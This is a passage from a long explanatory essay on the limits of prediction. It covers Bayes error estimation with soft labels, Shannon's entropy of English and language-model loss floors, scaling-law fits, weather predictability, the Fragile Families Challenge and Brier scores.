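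Without this assumption, calibration is not enough to estimate the Bayes error accurately. Ushio and colleagues consider a dataset in which half the items belong to each category and the categories never overlap, so the true Bayes error is zero. A predictor that gives every item a 50 percent probability of belonging to the first category is perfectly calibrated, because half the items do belong to it. But using these probabilities as soft labels gives an estimated Bayes error of 50 percent, the highest possible value.

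The constant predictor discards all the information in the photo. More generally, perfectly calibrated soft labels give the Bayes error for someone who knows only the soft label. Since removing information can't lower the Bayes error, the estimate can be too high but not too low, provided the annotators knew nothing relevant beyond what the photo shows. It therefore sets a lower bound on the performance ceiling but can't rule out a higher one. In the example, the estimate correctly implies that at least 50 percent accuracy is possible, but the actual ceiling is 100 percent.

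When Ushio and colleagues calibrated the CIFAR-10H labels, they got far more plausible estimates than before. Nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, so they checked the methods by adding a known amount of noise to the labels. If the true Bayes error is 2 percent and a researcher replaces a random fifth of the labels with coin flips, the Bayes error must rise to 11.6 percent, and a good estimate should rise with it. Isotonic calibration did well on most of the six datasets, as did Platt scaling, a simpler method that fits an S-shaped curve. Beta calibration, which fits a different family of curves, did much worse on several. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, its penalty was more than 30 times that of isotonic calibration.

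Before any noise is added, this check cannot rule out any estimate between zero and the error rate of the best known classifier. If the best classifier for a task is wrong 20 percent of the time, estimates of 1 percent and 19 percent both pass, although the first leaves room for 19 percentage points of improvement and the second for only one.

### Where repeated labels work

Repeated labels give the correct limit if they come from the same process as the labels used for scoring. For example, if a company scores content-moderation decisions by whether a randomly chosen rater agrees with them, disagreement among raters is irreducible error, because no classifier can predict which rater will be chosen.

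Ishida and colleagues created these conditions with Fashion-MNIST. They collected several human labels for each test picture and used them both to estimate the Bayes error and to score a network. The task was to separate five types of clothing, including shirts, coats and dresses, from everything else. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48 percent, and ResNet-18, an older and fairly small network, was wrong 3.85 percent of the time. By this estimate, a better network could reduce the error in predicting a human annotator's label by at most about 0.4 percentage points. The researchers had done little to tune the network, so they expected that others could close part of this gap.

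They also estimated the Bayes error of peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. For each paper they averaged the reviewers' scores, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and used the conference's decisions to convert the averages into probabilities of acceptance. The estimates ranged from 6.8 percent for 2017 to 9.6 percent for 2022. Papers with average scores near the borderline account for most of the estimated error, because their probability of acceptance is close to one half.

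Ushio and colleagues later extended the data to 32,829 submissions up to 2025. They describe the result as the chance that an ideal reviewer mistakenly rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. That claim is much stronger than the data support. The labels record the conference's decisions, which may have been wrong about which papers were good, so an ideal judge of quality might often disagree with them. The estimate also uses only one average score per paper, so someone who read the written reviews might predict the decisions better. The estimate measures how well average scores predict decisions, which is useful for studying the conference but is little evidence about the limits of judging research.

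The choice of score matters as well. Suppose a disease affects 1 percent of people, and all the cases occur in a high-risk tenth of the population, where one person in ten is ill. A classifier that calls everybody healthy is wrong 1 percent of the time. This is also the Bayes error, because even the high-risk people are probably healthy. Measured by error rate, the classifier therefore has no room for improvement, even though it is useless.

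Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, therefore extend the soft-label method to scores that suit rare conditions, such as the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates among ill and healthy people. Calling everybody healthy gives a balanced error rate of 50 percent, since it misses every ill person. Flagging the whole high-risk group catches every ill person and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy people, which gives a balanced error rate of 4.5 percent, the best possible. Headroom can therefore be zero on one score and large on another, even with the same population and information. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) extends the method to cases where mistakes are weighted differently for different groups of people.

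### Scores that are too good

An estimated limit can also help researchers find faults in a test. If 5 percent of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, and the errors follow no pattern, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95 percent. A model that scores 99 percent has probably been exposed to the key, for example through training data that included the test questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. A related problem, overfitting to the test set, arises when developers repeatedly choose the version of a model that scores best on the same public test.

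Ushio and colleagues mention detecting contamination as a use for these estimates. But as the Vision Transformer's result shows, a score above the estimated limit can also mean that the estimate is wrong. Before accusing anyone of training on the test set, a researcher can repeat the checks from that case by removing duplicated items, collecting new ones, and comparing how people produced the two sets of labels. After these checks, Ishida and colleagues found no strong evidence of overfitting, although the worse results on new photos suggested there might be some.

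Repeated labels can also point to individual mistakes in the benchmark's answer key. If 49 of 50 annotators call a photo a ship and the benchmark calls it a frog, the benchmark is probably wrong. Split votes are less informative, because the photo may be hard for people to classify. Checking suspect labels matters most when error rates are very low. The Vision Transformer appeared to make only five mistakes in 10,000 photos, so a handful of wrong labels could account for all of them.

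## Predicting text and the fitting of a floor to a learning curve

Estimates based on written text avoid the problem that spoiled the estimates for photos. When someone predicts the next letter of a book, the correct answer is already on the page, so no annotator's eyesight or attention affects the score. Researchers first used people's predictions to estimate the limit on how well text can be predicted in 1951. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now learn mainly by predicting text, and their developers estimate the same kind of limit by extrapolating how fast the models' errors shrink.

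### Guessing the next letter

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the American mathematician Claude Shannon described an experiment in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, trying again after each wrong guess until the letter was right. The passages used 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. In one passage of 102 symbols, the guesser got 79 right on the first try and needed more than five tries for only eight.

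Shannon wanted to know the entropy of English, which measures how uncertain the next letter is for someone who knows the true probabilities. If the possible next letters have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

averaged over everything that could come before. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If all 27 symbols were always equally likely, the entropy would be about 4.8 bits per letter. Knowing how common each letter is reduces it to 4.03, and knowing the preceding letter as well reduces it to 3.32.

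A text predictor assigns a probability to each possible next letter. Its loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the letter that came next. The entropy of the text is a floor on this loss. For example, if the next letter is A three-quarters of the time and B otherwise, a predictor that gives A a probability of 75 percent has a loss of 0.81 bits, which equals the entropy. A predictor that gives A 90 percent has a loss of 0.94 bits, and one that gives A 50 percent has a loss of 1 bit. No other probability gives a loss below 0.81 bits in the long run. Entropy is therefore the irreducible error of text prediction, and the loss of a real predictor on new text is only an upper bound on the entropy.

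Shannon's subject guessed letters without stating probabilities, so the results could bound the entropy but not determine it. Suppose a perfect guesser is right on the first try 80 percent of the time and on the second try otherwise. If every letter is an 80–20 choice, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If instead 60 percent of the letters are certain and the rest are even choices between two letters, the guesser does equally well, but the entropy is only 0.40 bits.

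Shannon calculated such bounds from samples of *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. When the guesser could see the 14 preceding letters, the entropy was between 1.2 and 2.1 bits per letter. With 100 preceding letters, the guesser was right on the first try 80 times out of 100, and the bounds fell to 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

The lower bound of 0.6 is less certain than it looks because its proof requires a perfect guesser. A person who misses some patterns makes English seem less predictable than it is, which can push the bound too high. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that slack elsewhere in the bound more than offset this error. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that he also had only one subject.

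In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets on the same book. Subjects divided their money among the 27 symbols. The money on the correct symbol grew 27-fold and they lost the rest, so a subject who put half on the right letter ended up with 13.5 times as much. The best long-run strategy is to bet in proportion to the probabilities, so the bets show the subject's probabilities, which the guesses left out, and the growth of the money gives the bettor's loss directly. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives the result as 1.25 bits per character, while *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives a range from 1.25 to 1.35. The lowest figure came from pooling several people's bets.

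Betting can't produce a lower bound, because someone else might always bet better. Together, the two experiments left headroom of up to 0.65 bits per letter, about half of the best human loss.

### What language models reach

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, so researchers can calculate its loss directly. Developers usually report this loss per token in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. To compare it with the human results, researchers first convert it to bits, at about 1.44 bits per nat. *LLMZip* (2023) explains that dividing the bits per token by the average number of characters per token then gives bits per character.

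For example, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or 3.7 bits. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, slightly lower than the bettors' figure. At 4.8 characters per token, which is typical of some models on web pages, it would be less than 0.8. Much of the apparent lead over people therefore depends on the rounded number of characters per token used in the conversion.

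*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four fairly small models while varying how much preceding text they could see. On web text, the models' losses were within Shannon's bounds when they could see 100 characters, and kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off. Poetry was harder to predict, and the losses on it seemed to level off.

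These results count against two extrapolations from Shannon's data. According to Scheibner and colleagues, Shannon thought his results suggested that the entropy levels off at around 100 characters, although he also wrote that patterns across paragraphs and chapters might lower it further. Hilberg later argued that the same data fitted a decline proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding characters, which would cut the entropy to a tenth between 100 and 10,000 characters. The models' losses fall much more slowly. Hilberg could still be right about the entropy itself, because the models may be missing patterns that a better predictor would use. Three of the four models had almost identical losses on long texts, but, as with closely matched Go engines, this could mean either that they are near the limit or that they share weaknesses.

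The comparison with people is also rough because the texts and alphabets differ. Shannon used one biography and 27 symbols, while Scheibner and colleagues used web pages and 93 characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation. In Shannon's tables, adding the space to the alphabet lowers the estimate based on word frequencies from 2.62 bits per letter to 2.14, because spaces are easy to predict.

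Contamination is another problem, because a language model's training data may contain the test text. Scheibner and colleagues therefore included dated BBC news articles in their collection so that they could test models on text published after training.

Shannon's range has nevertheless held up better than most of the limits proposed for the marathon. One reason is its width, since the upper end was more than twice the lower. Another is that his lower bound, like the old estimates of perfect play in Go, came from studying the task itself.

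### Fitting a floor

Researchers can also estimate the floor from machines alone, by measuring how the error shrinks as they train larger models on more data. They usually fit the formula

error = floor + A × (resources)^−α,

where the resources can be training data, computing power or model size, and A and α are positive numbers that they adjust to match the results. Each time the resources grow tenfold, the part of the error above the floor shrinks by the same factor. The fitted floor is the value that the error approaches but never crosses.

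Suppose a model has an error of 3.00, which falls to 2.50 with ten times the resources and to 2.25 with a hundred times. The first tenfold increase removes 0.50 and the second removes 0.25. If each further tenfold increase removes half as much as the one before, all the remaining increases together will remove another 0.25, so the floor is 2.00.

This answer is very sensitive to small errors in measurement. In the table below, only the third error changes.

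| Third error | Predicted error after the next step | Fitted floor | Improvement left after the third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.28 | 2.18 | 2.11 | 0.17 |
| 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 2.22 | 2.06 | 1.86 | 0.36 |

The third error differs by only 0.06 between the first and last rows, but the estimated room for improvement more than doubles. If the third error were 2.10, the fitted floor would be 0.50, and if it were below about 2.08, the floor would be negative, which is impossible. The prediction for the next step varies only half as much as the floor. As with speedrunning and marathon records, it is therefore easier to make a short-range forecast, such as when AI will match people at some task, than to estimate the final limit.

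More measurements help, but the most informative ones take the most resources. In the middle row, the error is still 0.25 above the floor. Bringing it within 0.01 of the floor, where the flattening would be obvious, would take about 44,000 times more resources.

### Two floors from the same experiments

The best-known fitted floor for language models comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, often called the Chinchilla study after one of its models. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. They then fitted the formula

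loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor. Their estimate of E was 1.69 nats per token.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the same formula. They got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors of the fit instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. The same mistake made some of their reported uncertainties far too small, since estimates that precise would have required about 600,000 training runs.

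The two formulas agree closely for models of the size Hoffmann's team trained. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, both predict a loss of 2.53. But for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original formula predicts 1.79 and the corrected one 1.88. The original prediction is below the corrected floor.

The loss can also level off because of the kind of model researchers train. If they keep a model at 1 billion parameters and only add data, the loss predicted by the corrected formula levels off at 2.17, well above the formula's floor of 1.82. Someone who had tested only models of that size could mistake 2.17 for the lowest loss any model could reach.

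A more careful fitting procedure doesn't solve the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) generated artificial results and looked for versions of the formula that fitted them almost as well as the best one. Two versions within 1 percent of the best fit gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75 for the computing power a model would need to reach a certain loss far beyond the range of the data. For results from four real series of models, versions that fitted at least as well as the usual procedure's fit differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the usual procedure had missed the best fit. They recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from nearly equal fits, which they can now calculate.

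Even that range is too narrow if the formula is wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicted the losses of larger models poorly, and did worse the further it extrapolated beyond the training data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several alternatives. One of them, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, has no floor, so its predicted loss approaches zero as models and datasets grow. Researchers who choose the Chinchilla formula therefore assume, before they look at any results, that a floor may exist.

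A learning curve can also combine several skills that improve at different speeds. Scheibner and colleagues followed one model through training and found that its predictions from short passages soon almost stopped improving, while its predictions from long passages kept improving slowly. A curve fitted to the early part of training would mostly reflect the fast improvement and could put the floor too high.

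### The faster fall of 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the losses of the company's models. The losses come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tested 13 models on the same collection of its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki proposed that AI developers use this measure to compare models and to agree on shared safety standards.

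OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, the average loss per token in nats, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

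The independent evaluator METR then analysed the change of pace in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting two joined straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

We would expect the opposite from the standard formula. If resources grow by the same factor every year, each year's improvement is smaller than the last, as in the invented example. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, resources that had been tripling every year would have to start growing about 2,400-fold a year, even if the models were no closer to the floor than before. Even if "resources" includes better algorithms, which achieve more with the same computing power, such a jump is hard to explain as steady progress along one curve.

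One explanation is that the slow period was unusual. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the steep fall is partly progress that had been delayed. Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, the decline to 0.76 has averaged only 0.04 to 0.05 a year. The improvement is still real, but this makes its recent pace a poor guide to the next few years.

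The measurements could also exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. If a new tokenizer uses 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token rises by about 5 percent even if the model predicts the code equally well. Such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have hidden some of the earlier progress, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI acknowledges the test collection is small. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

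The new losses rule out a floor much higher than 0.76 for this collection of code, since a model has already reached that loss. Pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so someone extrapolating from those models could easily have put the floor close to 0.9 and would have been proved wrong within a year.

But the results can't show how far below 0.76 the floor lies. If the loss continued to fall by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in less than five years. That is impossible as long as programmers choose some names and comments that nobody could predict, so the decline must slow down, but the straight line Cotra and colleagues fitted can't be used to estimate when. Fitting the standard formula would require knowing the resources used for each model, but OpenAI's graph shows only dates. Raschka would have liked to see the graph with computing power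 on the horizontal axis.

The new losses are much lower than the Chinchilla floors of 1.69 and 1.82, but they also don't refute them, because computer code is more repetitive than ordinary prose and the two sets of models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's losses, published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also fall over time. Differences in text and tokens make losses from different companies hard to compare, so the trend in each company's losses is more informative than the gap between them.

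Even an exact floor for the loss would not give a performance ceiling for other tasks. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to later stages of training and to models that reason before they answer. Pretraining loss measures neither, so a model can get much better at mathematics or forecasting while its pretraining loss barely changes.

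## Weather and life outcomes, where missing information sets the limit

Researchers got the fitted floors for language models by extrapolating from the models' own results. Meteorologists can estimate a limit for weather forecasts by calculating how fast two nearly identical states of the atmosphere drift apart. Social scientists have no such theory for people's lives. Instead, they have asked many teams to predict the same outcomes and looked at how well the best team did.

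### Why better measurements gain less and less time

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and that estimate always contains errors. The errors grow because the atmosphere is chaotic, but growth alone doesn't limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. If errors doubled every two days whatever their size, halving the starting error would always extend the forecast by two days, and sufficiently accurate measurements would make a forecast of any length possible.

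Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that some fluids can't be predicted beyond a fixed time, however finely they are measured, because errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a single thundercloud soon spoils the forecast for the storms around it, and later the forecast for the whole weather system. If measuring all patterns down to 1,000 kilometres across allows an eight-day forecast, measuring down to 500 kilometres might add four days, 250 kilometres two more, and 125 kilometres one more. If the gains keep halving in this way, the forecast never reaches 16 days. Such a fluid obeys exact laws, but Lorenz called it "observationally indistinguishable" from one that behaves partly at random.

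Weather forecasts have a finite limit only if small motions have enough energy. According to Lorenz's calculation, the energy spectrum has to fall less than eightfold each time the size of the motions halves. If it falls faster, better measurements might extend forecasts without limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes that meteorologists widely accept the theory but not the model behind it. The main objection, according to the paper, is that Lorenz combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a spectrum that doesn't suit them.

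The theory also doesn't determine how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Lorenz (1975) wrote that it gives no rate of decay, and that the first ideas about the rate came from very simple computer models. The familiar two-week figure goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

### Ten days now, perhaps fifteen at most

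Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful if its predicted departures from normal weather correlate at 0.6 or higher with the departures that occur. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the useful range at about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. Forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks improved even more. In 2016, the average error of five-day forecasts was smaller than that of two-day forecasts in 1990.

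To find out how much further ahead weather could be forecast, Zhang and colleagues treated the main European weather model as perfect. They ran groups of ten 20-day forecasts from six starting dates. When the starting states in a group differed by as much as present measurement errors, the forecasts became as different as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days. When the starting differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. Cutting errors in the starting state to a tenth, which may never be achievable, would therefore gain at most about five days.

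They found that a simple equation described the growth of the error well:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β is the rate at which small-scale motions such as thunderstorms add new error. The researchers measured ε as energy, so reducing wind errors by a factor of 10 reduces ε by a factor of 100.

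The invented values α = 0.5 and β = 0.001 per day roughly reproduce their result. With these values, reducing the starting error ε from 1 percent to 0.01 percent extends the forecast by 3.5 days, but removing the remaining error completely adds only a little over two hours. If β were zero, the same hundredfold reduction would add about nine days, and each further hundredfold reduction would add another nine. The two-week limit therefore depends on β.

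The limit is also much shorter for small weather patterns. Zhang and colleagues estimated it at less than three days for patterns under 200 kilometres across and less than ten days for those under 1,000 kilometres. The limit can be longer for averages of many forecasts, because averaging cancels some of their random errors. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher found that groups of forecasts had some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

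The meteorologists Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh objected to the experiments, partly because the models contain errors. Sun (2020) answered in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* that model error doesn't affect the intrinsic limit. This is true by definition, since that limit assumes a nearly perfect model. But the estimate of 15 days is correct only if errors grow as fast in the model as in the real atmosphere. A second model with a finer grid gave similar error growth, although the team could run only one pair of ten-day simulations with it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that better models could change the estimate, and thought 15 days was more likely to be too long than too short.

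### A machine-learning model with the benefit of hindsight

Machine-learning weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) used one of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit.

The researchers first ran a forecast from a standard reconstruction of the weather on a past date and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated which changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made those changes, and ran the forecast again. After many rounds on the first two days of the forecast, they extended it by three days at a time and repeated the process.

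For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. In 61 cases they continued the process up to 32 days, and those forecasts remained useful, by the 0.6 standard, for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting state required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that some starting states do produce skillful forecasts for this long. They argue that no starting state should have done so if small-scale errors destroyed all skill within two weeks, and suggest that these errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already found that errors in large patterns may often limit regional weather forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales.

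But the adjusted starting states may not be closer to the true state of the atmosphere. Each contains about 10.8 million adjustable numbers, and because GraphCast is chaotic, tiny changes to them have large effects weeks later. The procedure could use this sensitivity to steer GraphCast towards the known outcome. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting states to another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced Pangu-Weather's four-day forecast error by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather can't use all the adjusted information, but part of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

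Another objection is that these models leave out the process that is supposed to cause the limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that tiny errors in Pangu-Weather do not show the rapid initial growth seen in physics-based models, and Vonich and Hakim found the same in GraphCast. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, reported a similar problem in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Their evidence is weaker because they used a single starting date. Three of the models also started with so much variation at scales of about 400 kilometres that no further growth could be observed there.

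*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing error growth to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has separate versions that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead, and it makes longer forecasts by repeating these steps. When the researchers ran each version on its own, small errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version but rapidly in the 1-hour version, much as in a physics-based model. But the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. The researchers argue that the versions with longer steps learn the average effect of small motions on large ones, but not how quickly small errors grow.

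A model can therefore forecast well partly because it lacks this growth, but then its behaviour can't show how much the growth limits forecasts of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, which includes all the small-scale motions. This is a good reply to the objection that they only measured how predictable GraphCast is, but it doesn't remove the problem of hindsight.

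In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and instead adjusted a small part of GraphCast to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent they got by adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87 percent. Since such different corrections work about equally well, the improvement from adjusting the starting state does not show that the original state was wrong.

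Vonich and Hakim also tried keeping only the changes to the starting state that improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts too. The improvement from the starting state alone then fell from 79 to 31 percent in GraphCast, but rose from 14 to 21 percent in Pangu-Weather. So more than half of GraphCast's original improvement may have had little to do with the true state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit, because they can't separate real skill from overfitting. The estimate of about two weeks still stands, although it depends on simulations.

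### What 160 teams could not predict

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out. The contest used data from a long-running study of more than 4,000 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, and tested the children's cognitive development, which produced 12,942 pieces of information (features) about each family from the child's birth to age 9.

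The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- the household's material hardship
- whether the household had been evicted
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training

The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for about half of the families and scored their predictions on other families. In total, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

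The score was R², which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and close to 0 for the other four outcomes. The best result for grades, an R² of 0.19, corresponds to a typical error only 10 percent smaller than that from predicting the average for every child. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so different methods tended to fail on the same children.

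A low R² can make predictions look worse than they are when an outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6 percent of the families in the training data had been evicted, compared with 21 percent in which the caregiver had lost a job. Suppose half of all families have a 3 percent risk of eviction and the other half have a 9 percent risk. Someone who knew each family's exact risk would get an R² of only 0.016, even though one group is three times as likely to be evicted as the other. So a score near zero for eviction doesn't mean the predictions were useless for finding families at higher risk.

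The sociologist Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, gave Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs two possible explanations (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the causes of these errors. They began by splitting the average squared error into two parts:

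E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

X is everything the survey recorded about a child, Y is the child's outcome, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among children with identical survey data. The second term is the learning error, which measures how far the prediction is from the true average outcome for those children.

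Suppose two kinds of children are equally common and have identical survey data, but one kind has a grade average of 2.0 and the other 3.0. An algorithm predicts 2.8 for all of them. Its squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, or 0.34 on average. The best possible prediction, 2.5, would still have an average squared error of 0.25, which is the irreducible error. The remaining 0.09 is learning error. More data on similar children could bring the prediction closer to 2.5, but only new information could distinguish the two kinds.

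Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. Some errors came from events after age 9. One girl, whom they call Bella, began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles attended an online school from the basement for one term and often played video games there. He reported a grade average of 1.75, but the algorithm had predicted 3.15.

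In other cases, the survey missed something that already existed. Lola's elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and she used her grandparents' address to attend a better school. Her average was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview, she described fights, her mother calling the police, and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

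These stories are plausible, but they don't prove that the missing facts would have improved the predictions. Someone who knows that a child has done badly can easily find an event that seems to explain it, and other children may do well after similar events. The researchers reduced this risk by having someone who didn't know the child's grades lead each interview. But to measure how much a parent's death adds to the error, they would also need to know how losing a parent affected many other children.

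Learning error is hard to avoid with so few families. Even if researchers kept only 1,000 of the 12,942 features and considered only separate effects and pairwise interactions, they would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from the outcomes of 2,121 children. Adding more families would reduce only the learning error. Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because there would be more to estimate.

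Lundberg and colleagues do not say how much of the error belongs to each part. The data alone aren't enough to determine this, because each child has only one outcome and no other child is likely to have the same 12,942 answers. For the same reason, single labels aren't enough to estimate the Bayes error without further assumptions. The best teams might already be close to the ceiling, or the same features could allow much better predictions if the irreducible error is small.

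*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to calling error "irreducible", because the error depends on what information is available. Lundberg and colleagues largely agree, since they define irreducible error only for a particular task. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used a different kind of information, essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Using language models to analyse the essays, it predicted the writers' cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. The Challenge's results don't show how well anyone could predict from essays like these, because its teams had only the survey data.

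### Agreement among competitors

Arvind Narayanan co-wrote the Challenge paper with many others and later argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that forecasters are near the limit. In the Challenge, 160 teams tried many methods and none did much better than a simple regression, which could be read as evidence for such a limit.

But many competitors can score about the same and still be far below the ceiling. In the example of the company that knows only its customers' numbers, the ceiling is 100 percent if every customer has a fixed answer to the offer. If 160 teams saw 2,000 of the million answers and had to predict the rest, they would all get about 50 percent right, however clever their methods. Their similar scores show only that they have learned about equally much from the same data. Likewise, betting markets and simple statistical models predict sports results about equally well, but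 this doesn't show that they are near the limit of predictability.

Lorenz's argument applies much more widely than the Challenge's result. It covers forecasters and machines that don't exist yet, because it doesn't depend on how well current forecasters do. If small errors grow and spread as he described, no method of learning from past weather can avoid the limit as long as measurements of the atmosphere contain any error. The argument's weak point is its assumption about error growth, which researchers can test with better models and observations. The Challenge's weak point is that its result could change if a team found a better method, or if the study included ten times as many families or asked different questions.

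The organisers of such a contest could learn more by giving the teams different amounts of training data. If the best score kept rising as they added families, the teams would clearly still have learning error to remove. If it stopped rising, the case for a ceiling would be stronger but not conclusive. In the contest with customer numbers, the score would stay at about 50 percent whether the teams saw 1,000 answers or 2,000.

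## Forecasting world events

Meteorologists can run a weather model from two slightly different states to see how far the outcomes diverge, but nobody can do this with an election or a war. The dispute over whether forecasters are near their limit therefore depends on how much the best human forecasters outscore simple methods and how AI systems now score against those forecasters.

### The lowest possible Brier score

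The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, which count as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true probability of p given the information set, and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

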